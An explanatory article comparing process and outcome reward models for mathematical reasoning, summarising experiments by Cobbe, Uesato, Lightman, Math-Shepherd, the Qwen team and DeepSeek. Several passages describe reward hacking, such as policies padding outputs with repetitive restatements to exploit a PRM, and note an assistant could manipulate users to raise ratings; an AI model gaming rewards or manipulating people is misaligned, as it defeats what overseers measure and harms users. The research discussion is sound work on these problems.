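# Process reward models and outcome reward models for reasoning

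## What outcome and process reward models are

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. Developers have two main ways to build one for a language model that solves problems in written steps. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether final answers are correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, traditionally by estimating the probability that it is correct. Both grew out of research on mathematical word problems in 2021 and 2022. Developers use them to select good solutions and to train reasoning models. Some researchers also consider feedback on steps a safer way to train AI systems than feedback on outcomes.

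### The model that writes and the model that scores

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy, or generator. Given a maths problem, it usually writes some steps and then the answer. The steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and writing them helps the model solve problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that one model solved 20.6% of problems with written steps, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer alone.

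A policy normally draws each token at random from the likely candidates, so it can get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on another. A reward model is useful for choosing between such attempts. Best-of-N selection does this without changing the policy. The policy writes N solutions, the reward model scores each of them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

The other use is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The policy generates solutions, a scorer scores each one, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more likely. Mistakes in the scorer matter more here because training pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates. Getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

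A verifiable reward doesn't need a learned scorer. It comes from a fixed check, such as comparing an answer with the answer key or running tests on code. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits of such checks: they need problems with known answers, and most return only a pass or a fail at the very end. A reward model can score a solution to a new problem without an answer key.

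### The outcome reward model

The ORM goes back to Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who called it a verifier. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their paper introduced the idea but not the name "ORM". They worked with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

The verifier takes a problem and a candidate solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. Its training labels record only whether each solution reached the correct final answer. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator briefly on the problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each one, marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier on the marked solutions. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked one. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion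 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion that answered on its own. Generating more solutions improved performance up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that, performance fell. They attribute the fall to solutions that fool the verifier, which is a mild case of reward hacking without reinforcement learning.

The verifier outputs a probability after every token, not just the last. During training, every token in a solution gets the same label, right or wrong, based on the final answer. The usual penalty for a prediction *p* is −log *p* if the solution was right and −log(1 − *p*) if it was wrong, so a prediction of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1 if the solution was right and 2.3 if it was wrong. If 100 training solutions share the same opening steps and 30 of them end in the right answer, the prediction with the lowest total penalty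 at that point is 0.30. The probability partway through a solution is therefore an estimate of how likely a solution from this generator is to end in the right answer, given how it begins.

Cobbe and colleagues show how such forecasts change over the course of a solution. In one example, the score starts high, falls as the working goes wrong, and ends low after the solution gives a total of $64 instead of $88. They also tried a version that scored only the finished solution. It learned faster but soon began to overfit, and the token-by-token version overtook it. They suspect that forecasting at every token pushes the verifier to assess the reasoning and not just memorise answers.

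### Right answers from wrong steps

The label is the weak point of this design. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a solution to this problem: Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days?

The model's first step correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. In the second step, the model writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. That is the correct answer, but the second step is nonsense. Checking the answer would not catch the error, and neither would checking the arithmetic, because both multiplications are correct and the error is in the second step's statements. If this solution went into an ORM's training data, every token,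 including those in "there are 2 days in a day", would be labeled "right".

Uesato and colleagues chose the example because it was bad, and it came from a policy trained only on final answers, but solutions that reach correct answers through faulty steps are not rare. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people checked correct-answer solutions from a stronger model, they found faulty steps in a substantial share of them, and the share grew as the problems got harder.

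To measure this, Uesato and colleagues report two figures. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. If a policy gets 170 of 200 problems right, and 17 of those 170 solutions contain a wrong step, its final-answer error is 15% and its trace error is 10%. Trace error leaves out solutions with wrong final answers because anyone with the answer key can discard those, whereas checking against the key would not catch the face-mask solution.

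An outcome label can also mark good steps as wrong. If a solution has nine good steps and one slip that leads to a wrong answer, all ten steps are labelled "wrong". Working out which steps caused a good or bad result is called credit assignment, and a reward model trained on outcome labels must do it without any labels for individual steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that this hurts most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and learning that one more failed adds little information.

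An ORM can still learn something about reasoning. In one example from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a correct answer but a faulty explanation. Experiments by Uesato and colleagues provide evidence about how much an ORM can learn about reasoning.

### The process reward model

A PRM's training labels come from judgements of individual steps. Uesato and colleagues, who introduced the names ORM and PRM, showed human annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A mistake counted as major if the step stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing that step. Every step before the marked one was labelled "correct", and the marked step and all later steps were labelled "incorrect".

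Their ORM and PRM were otherwise alike. Each was a language model that scored every step by predicting the word "correct" or "incorrect" after it. The training labels determine what that score estimates.

| | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The problem and the solution so far | The problem and the solution so far |
| Label in training | Whether the final answer is right, copied to every step | Whether the steps so far are correct, as judged by a person |
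| Number after a step | Chance of eventually reaching the right answer | Chance that the steps so far are correct |
| Labels for the face-mask solution | "Correct" throughout | "Correct", then "incorrect" from the second step on |

A PRM and an ORM can give the same step very different scores. For example, if a policy solves a hard problem only once in twenty attempts and has just written a correct first step, an accurate PRM scores that step near 1, while an accurate ORM scores it near 0.05 because most solutions that begin this way still go wrong later.

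Lightman and colleagues changed the labelling slightly by having annotators mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first negative one. Neutral covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. One reason to stop at the first negative step is that a later step that builds on a false result can't clearly be called correct or incorrect. The resulting score estimates how likely a step is to be correct, given that the solution has been sound up to that point.

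### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N selection requires one score per solution, so a PRM's step scores have to be reduced to one. Three common ways to do this are multiplying the step scores, taking the lowest, and taking the last.

Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes. Using the lowest step score instead rests on a cruder idea, that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step.

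Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of a solution the scores 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.95. The fourth step is probably wrong. The product of the scores is about 0.36 and the minimum is 0.40. Another solution has 40 sound steps, each scored 0.97, so its minimum is 0.97 but its product is only about 0.30. Ranking by product therefore puts the flawed solution above the sound one, while ranking by minimum puts them in the right order.

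The error comes from poor calibration. If steps scored 0.97 really did fail 3% of the time, independently of one another, a 40-step solution would be flawless only 30% of the time, and the product of its scores would be an accurate estimate. But if a scorer habitually gives 0.97 to steps that are clearly correct, each score is slightly too low, and multiplication compounds the error. In this example, the sound solution falls behind once it has more than 33 steps.

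The minimum ignores how many doubtful steps a solution has, so a solution with ten steps at 0.41 beats one with a single step at 0.40 and otherwise perfect steps. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' experiments. When their PRM picked from 1,860 solutions per problem, it found a correct answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They kept the product and acknowledged its slight bias against solutions with more steps.

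The last score is the natural choice for an ORM because its final forecast is based on the whole solution. For the two solutions above, taking the last score gives 0.95 and 0.97, which barely reflects the bad fourth step. This method works much better when each step score is a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct. Some PRMs are trained on labels of this kind, which developers estimate by completing a solution many times from a given step and counting the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that multiplying these scores makes no sense because they all estimate the probability of the same event. Four successive forecasts of 0.5 mean that the solution has an even chance of success, but their product is about 0.06.

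The evidence mostly fits this account. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last score worked best for a PRM trained on forecast-type labels, and noted that this amounts to using the PRM like an ORM. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score did poorly for PRMs trained on human step labels and much better for those trained on labels derived from answers. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference.

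### Process supervision without a PRM, and the reverse

Process supervision is feedback on each step, given by a person or an automated system. Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result only. A process reward model (PRM) is a model rather than a type of feedback, and despite its name, it is often trained without process supervision.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a step scorer using only final-answer correctness. After each step, their model estimates the probability that the solution already contains an error. A formula combines these estimates into an overall score, giving more weight to the higher ones, and training compares that score with whether the final answer was wrong. When they used only the highest estimate instead, the model collapsed into an ORM. The last estimate covers the entire solution, so the model could match the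 label with that estimate alone and leave the earlier ones meaningless. With the weighted combination, every step's estimate affects the overall score.

It works only to a limited extent. Jia and colleagues reach an average score of 40.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Zhang and colleagues report 56.5 for a PRM trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on human step labels.

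An ORM of a particular form can also provide step rewards without any step labels. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), a solution's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, so each step's share of the total can serve as its reward.

Process supervision can also happen without a reward model. Uesato and colleagues count plain imitation of human-written solutions as process supervision because the policy learns from every step. They also observe that people who judge steps may be relying on how such steps tend to turn out, in which case their feedback is about outcomes even though it is given step by step. Lightman and colleagues ran some experiments in which a solution counted as correct only if a large PRM approved every step. The smaller model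 in training still received one label per solution, which is outcome supervision, but such a label can catch the face-mask mistake.

As a result, the terms are now used more loosely. Zhang and colleagues reserve "PRM" for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a PRM's step score as the probability of a correct final answer, which is the quantity Uesato and colleagues assign to the ORM. In the five-step solution above, if the scores rate the correctness of each step, the 0.40 marks a probable mistake and the solution is suspect. If they instead predict eventual success, the estimated chance was only 0.40 at the fourth step but rose to 0.95 by the end, so the final score is the one to use.

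## The two experiments that compared them

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school math problems. Both led to about the same share of right answers, but feedback on steps led to sounder reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used competition math problems and found that a process reward model was clearly better than an outcome reward model at picking out solutions with right answers.

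### Training a policy on steps or on answers

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of problems that need only basic arithmetic. Each problem has a human-written solution and a whole-number answer that a program can check. They started all their policies from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

The most process-based method was supervised finetuning, which trained the model further on the human-written solutions as examples of the desired output. The most outcome-based method started with a prompt containing five worked examples, then improved the policy through reinforcement learning on final answers alone.

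The reinforcement learning took the form of expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced this method for the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves quickly, and a slower search looks ahead to find better ones. The network learns to imitate the search, and the search then improves because the network guides it towards promising moves. For word problems, the search consists of generating many candidates and keeping the good ones. The policy trains on those, and the cycle repeats. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds with each of three filters:

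- In final-answer reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and only solutions with the right answer could enter the training data.
- In ORM reinforcement learning, the policy also wrote 96 solutions, but the filter kept the one with the highest ORM score.
- In PRM reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 96 versions of the next step. The PRM picked one, and the policy continued from there until it reached an answer or had written 15 steps.

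At test time, each policy again generated 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the system chose the most common final answer by majority vote. With a reward model, it added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and returned the best-scoring solution for that answer.

The ORM's labels required only the answer key, but people had to label individual solution steps for the PRM. After removing unreliable annotations, Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. They chose problems that the finetuned policy's majority vote got wrong. Because the dataset was small, they trained the PRM by finetuning the trained ORM on the step labels.

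### Similar answers, different working

The table gives the main results. "Prompted" policies started from the five worked examples and "finetuned" ones from the human-written solutions.

| Policy | How the system chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Prompted, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
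| Finetuned | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Finetuned | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Prompted, then final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompted, then ORM RL | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Finetuned, then ORM RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Finetuned, then PRM RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

*RL = reinforcement learning.*

Without a reward model, policies trained to imitate human solutions and policies trained only on final answers had almost the same final-answer error, 22.3% and 23.5%. Training on final answers needed one to four tokens of human supervision per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution. This comparison was between two ways of training a policy and did not involve a PRM.

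The policies differed more in their reasoning steps. Among solutions with right answers, 11.4% of those from the finetuned policy contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of those from the policy that had learned from answers. When an ORM helped choose the solution, these figures fell to 4.4% and 12.4%.

Uesato and colleagues then replaced the answer check with an ORM during training, and trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% and final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. This is surprising because the ORM had learned only from final answers, and its score only estimates what the answer check measures exactly.

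The trace-error figures are rough. Two people judged about 200 correct-answer solutions from each policy. The low end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both people found an error, and the high end counts it if either did. For the fall from 12.4% to 5.5%, the low ends are 2.1% and 2.6%, or about four and five solutions, so the improvement appears only when errors that just one person found are included. The difference between 19.8% and 11.4% is better supported, because the low ends are 7.9% and 4.8%. Errors in solutions with right answers are often debatable. Uesato and colleagues printed five solutions that annotators had marked as flawed, and considered one of them correct.

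### What the ORM had learned

One explanation for the ORM's effect on reasoning is that it had learned to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions on 913 steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Part of this difference is expected, because a good ORM may predict a high chance of success after a correct first step even if the solution later goes wrong. That prediction matches the step label and not the outcome label. But the pattern also held at the last step of each solution, where the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. An ORM that only checked answers would have agreed better with the outcome labels there.

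Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for an ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer. This would also explain why choosing solutions with an ORM cut the finetuned policy's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, which checking answers alone could not do.

They caution that mathematics may be a special case. A wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards sound steps too. In other areas, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. An assistant might raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users, and training a model to predict those ratings would not teach it to penalise the manipulation.

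The PRM did only slightly better than the ORM in the direct comparison. With the finetuned policy, its final-answer error was 0.7 percentage points lower, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems, and the ranges for trace error overlap almost completely.

### Harder problems and 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used a much harder test, the MATH dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). It contains 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. The best language model tested in that paper solved 6.9%. Several university students also tried 20 problems each. One who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

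Lightman and colleagues tested which reward model could best choose among solutions written by one fixed generator. The generator's only special training taught it to put each step on a new line. All the large models in the experiment came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained on human feedback.

To train the PRM, they collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The dataset includes 4,500 of the 5,000 problems in MATH's official test set, so they kept the other 500 for evaluation. Finding people who could judge the steps was hard. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) said the team ended up recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics.

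The labellers stopped at the first negative step partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback then show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and process supervision also shows where it is.

A reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The PRM had misjudged at least one step in each of these. The team retrained the PRM several times as labels came in and used each new version to choose the next solutions.

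The ORM learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions to each problem, labeled by an automatic answer check. Its training set was about ten times the size of the PRM's, and the two sets had no solutions in common.

| Test | Solutions per problem | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 1,860 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 100 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
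| AP Chemistry (60) | 100 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 100 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 100 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All four exam groups (234) | 100 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM found right answers to 29 more problems than the ORM, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. The other rows cover recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and recent AMC mathematics competitions. The PRM scored highest on all of them. The ORM did worse than majority voting on every AP exam and beat it overall only because of the AMC problems. The exams are small, though, and a single AP Calculus problem changes the score by more than two percentage points.

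### Separating the labels from the data

These results don't isolate the effect of step labels. The PRM and ORM learned from different solutions, in different quantities, and the PRM's were chosen to be difficult. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would not have solved this, because that dataset, PRM800K, contains too many wrong answers to train an ORM well. The ORM's labels also put it at a disadvantage, because the answer check wrongly approves solutions like the face-mask one. Lightman and colleagues were unsure whether to attribute this problem to outcome supervision in general or to the answer check in particular.

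Repeating the exercise with human labellers would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label data for much smaller models, which had used about 200 times less computation in pretraining. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. Three groups of reward models then learned from identical solutions with different labels:

- step labels from the large PRM
- one label per solution from the large PRM, which approved a solution only if it approved every step
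- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

At every training set size, the models trained on step labels were best at choosing among 500 solutions. Models trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, and models trained on labels from the answer check came last. Because only the labels differed, this result is stronger evidence for process supervision than the gap between 78.2% and 72.4%.

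The middle group also helps explain the advantage. Replacing the answer check with the large PRM's verdict removed most of the false approvals and closed part of the gap. Lightman attributed the rest to the greater detail of step labels and thought an ORM might catch up with much more data. If so, part of the benefit of step labels is that they teach the same thing with fewer examples.

The large PRM is an imperfect substitute for human judges, since its labeling mistakes went into the small models' training. But it supplied both the step labels and the middle group's labels, so its mistakes affected both sides of that comparison.

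Lightman and colleagues used the same arrangement to measure the benefit of active learning, in which a system selects the examples that seem most worth labelling. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. They then selected solutions for labelling: 80% were the most convincing wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. From the slopes of lines fitted to the results, they estimated that each label on a solution selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly selected solutions.

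That estimate covers a single round of selection. The researchers also tried retraining the selecting model repeatedly, as they had done while building PRM800K, but training became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better.

### Why the results differ

Compared with Uesato and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues used a more capable base model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. They think the number of labels is the main reason their results differed from Uesato's.

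The base model is the easiest of these to rule out, because process supervision also won among the small models.

The number of labels is a convincing explanation for the near tie between Uesato and colleagues' PRM and ORM. Their ORM was trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions, which is over 400 times as many as their annotators labelled for the PRM. In the large OpenAI comparison, the ORM had only about ten times as much data as the PRM. Uesato and colleagues' PRM also began as a copy of the ORM, and a few thousand step labels may not have changed it much. Each step label could therefore still be far more useful than an outcome label.

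There is less evidence about the effect of difficulty. Uesato and colleagues tried their systems on MATH's prealgebra problems, which were harder for the systems than GSM8K. Final-answer error was 67.7% with the PRM and 65.4% with the ORM, so the PRM showed no advantage. Hard problems should favour step labels because they make credit assignment harder for an ORM, but this result suggests that difficulty alone is not enough to give the PRM an advantage. The evidence is weak because neither reward model had trained on such problems.

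The number of solutions to choose from might also explain part of the difference between the results. The PRM's lead on MATH grew with that number, and Uesato and colleagues generated only 96 solutions per problem. But the PRM led by nine percentage points on the exams with 100 solutions per problem, so the number of solutions can't explain the whole difference either.

Neither team ran a direct test, which would train a PRM for GSM8K on hundreds of thousands of step labels, or one for MATH on about 10,000. Even the smallest training set in OpenAI's small-scale study, with one solution per problem, contained several times as many solutions as the DeepMind annotators had labelled.

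### What the OpenAI experiment left out

Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. A solution like the face-mask example would have counted as a success, so the 78.2% can include problems that the system solved with faulty reasoning. They did not report trace error, and the best evidence on whether reward models reduce it is still the DeepMind study, whose raters disagreed.

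They also never used a reward model to train the generator. The step labels trained only the PRM, and the generator wrote the same solutions whichever reward model chose among them. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), could suggest that the generator was trained this way, because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Lightman described using the labels to train models that write better solutions as an open question.

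Of the two teams, only Uesato and colleagues trained a policy with a PRM. It did no better than one trained with an ORM, with 12.9% final-answer error against 12.7% and 3.8% trace error against 3.4%. Their PRM was trained on few labels, and their method of choosing one step at a time may have limited its performance. When they tried that method at test time, all 96 versions of a step often contained the same mistake, so there was no good option for the PRM to choose.

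## Process rewards in the training of reasoning models

Uesato and colleagues had too few step labels to test PRM training properly, and human labelling is slow and expensive. From late 2023, researchers generated step labels automatically from final answers, and policies trained on them improved. Yet DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, learned to reason from simple checks of its answers, and its developers reported that the benefits of PRMs had not justified the effort. Newer process rewards have outperformed answer checks in small trials, but only in the number of correct answers.

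### Labels without labellers

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labels with automatic ones, called rollout labels. To label a step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from there, and a program compares each answer with the answer key. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and a hard label is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 otherwise.

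Suppose 6 of 8 completions succeed from the point just before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed from the point just after it. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.25. In reinforcement learning, 0.75 is the value of the position before the step, 0.25 is the step's Q-value, and the difference of −0.5 is its advantage. The soft label for this step is 0.25, but the hard label is 1 because two completions succeeded. Eight completions give only a rough estimate. If the true chance after the step were 0.5, two or fewer of the eight would succeed about one time in seven.

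Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions using eight completions per step. They also labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels from four completions by a strong completer agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions, probably because one lucky completion is enough to get a bad step marked as correct.

Math-Shepherd then trained small policies by reinforcement learning, rewarding them either after every step with its PRM or only at the end with an ORM. One 7-billion-parameter policy started at 28.6% on MATH and reached 31.3% with the ORM and 33.0% with the PRM. On GSM8K, it rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the ORM and 84.1% with the PRM. A second policy also improved with the ORM and improved more with the PRM. These results favored process rewards more than DeepMind's did, but both rewards came from learned scorers. No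 run used a direct check of the final answer as the reward, although every training problem had a known answer.

After reinforcement learning, the PRM also lost its advantage over majority voting at choosing among 256 solutions to MATH problems. It had led by 37.3% to 35.1% beforehand, but trailed by 41.1% to 42.3% afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger policy.

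### Useful steps and correct steps

A rollout label measures how much a step helps a particular completer reach the right answer, so a correct step can get a low label if it begins a method that the completer can't finish. A wrong step can also get a high label. In the face-mask solution, the second step is nonsensical but already contains the number 12, so nearly every completion would give the right answer and the step would get a high label.

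Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, measured the consequences by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. They evaluated the PRMs on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven sets of problems, and on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so a model can't do well by approving everything.

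| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model asked to judge each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The labels rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The best-of-8 differences are small, and plain majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs. The ProcessBench differences are much larger, and the PRM trained on human labels scored highest with less than a third of the data.

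The PRM trained on rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, it scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part, it scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the human-label PRM, and it marked an error in almost half of the solutions that had none. A completer that usually fails on such problems will often fail even after a correct step, so the label partly reflects how hard the problem is.

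Best-of-8 hides this weakness because it scores only the final answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng et al., 2024) had people check solutions with right answers and found a wrong step in 3.5% of them for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly rejects these flawed solutions can score lower in best-of-8. When the answer was right but a step was wrong, a PRM that the Qwen team trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

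Zhang and colleagues addressed this by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judging model agreed on where it went wrong. This kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did roughly as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered this way, their 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat majority voting in best-of-8 by 1.4 percentage points. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. But OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when they asked it to find the errors, which showed that a general reasoning model could judge steps well without being built as a PRM.

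### When outcome data are enough

Rollout labels use knowledge about answers to score steps, which raises the question of how much step labels can add in principle. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare a learner that sees a reward for every step with one that sees only the total reward. They prove that the learner that sees only the total needs more data by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This factor may grow like the square or cube of the number of steps, for example, but it does not double with each additional step.

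Their method treats each total as a sum of unknown step rewards and looks for the step-reward function whose sums best fit the observed totals. For a new policy, the error in the predicted average reward is then at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / D)

Here H is the number of steps, D is the number of solutions in the data, K is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee can still require a lot of data, since ten times as many steps may require a thousand times as many solutions for the same error.

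C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the new policy takes a step to how often the old policy that produced the data took it in the same situation. If the new policy takes a step that the old policy never took there, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The data need to cover only individual steps, not whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence, while the ratio for any single step may be as low as 2. This advantage depends on different solutions passing through the same situations. For a language model, the situation is all the text written so far, which by the last token contains the whole solution. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that covering steps then essentially means covering whole solutions, so C can be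 enormous for the models this debate is about.

The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards. An answer check gives the face-mask solution the same total as a sound one. If the true step rewards include a penalty for nonsense, that total is not their sum, and the theorem doesn't apply. If they reward only the right answer, the theorem applies but guarantees only right answers. In either case, the theorem doesn't show that training on an answer check removes wrong steps.

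In a second result, on rollouts, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. When only the final answer earns a reward, each advantage is the estimated reward after a step minus the estimate before it, so a solution's advantages add up to its final reward minus the starting estimate. Every solution to the problem has the same starting estimate, so solutions with right answers get the highest total.

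Q-values don't cancel in this way. Suppose the starting estimate is 0.5. A right solution has estimates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 after its four steps, and a wrong one has 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The Q-values add up to 2.5 for the right solution and 2.7 for the wrong one, while the advantages add up to +0.5 and −0.5. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct a problem in which the policy that maximizes Q-value rewards scores at least a third of a point below the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1. They count Math-Shepherd among the methods that rely on Q-values. Its gains show that such rewards can work in practice, though they aren't guaranteed to.

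### Why DeepSeek-R1 went without PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a training approach that focused on checking answers. The first model, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning without any worked solutions to imitate. The main reward was verifiable and given for correct answers to maths problems and working code, a second reward enforced the output format, and neither scored the reasoning itself.

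For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 were right and the format rewards were equal, each right solution scored about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm applied each solution's score to all of its steps, including bad steps in right solutions and good steps in wrong ones. Training with this crude credit assignment still raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

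DeepSeek gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a policy trained against a learned scorer will eventually exploit it, and retraining the scorer to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process.

The third reason applies equally to ORMs, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds of learned reward for reasoning tasks. It did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The discussion of PRMs gives no figures, so the size of their disadvantage is unknown. DeepSeek also says that its failure with PRMs doesn't prove they can't work, and that they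 are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search.

DeepSeek-R1 later scored 97.3% on MATH-500, the same 500 problems on which OpenAI's PRM had reached 78.2%. The underlying models were so different that this is not a controlled comparison of rewards. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but is not a reasoning model, already scored 90.2%.

### Attempts to bring process rewards back

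A policy can hack a PRM in very simple ways. If it earns the sum of its step scores, and restating an earlier result scores 0.9, ten restatements earn 9 points. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, observed this kind of failure when they trained a policy on a standard PRM's scores alone. The reward climbed quickly while the outputs became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report PRM rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

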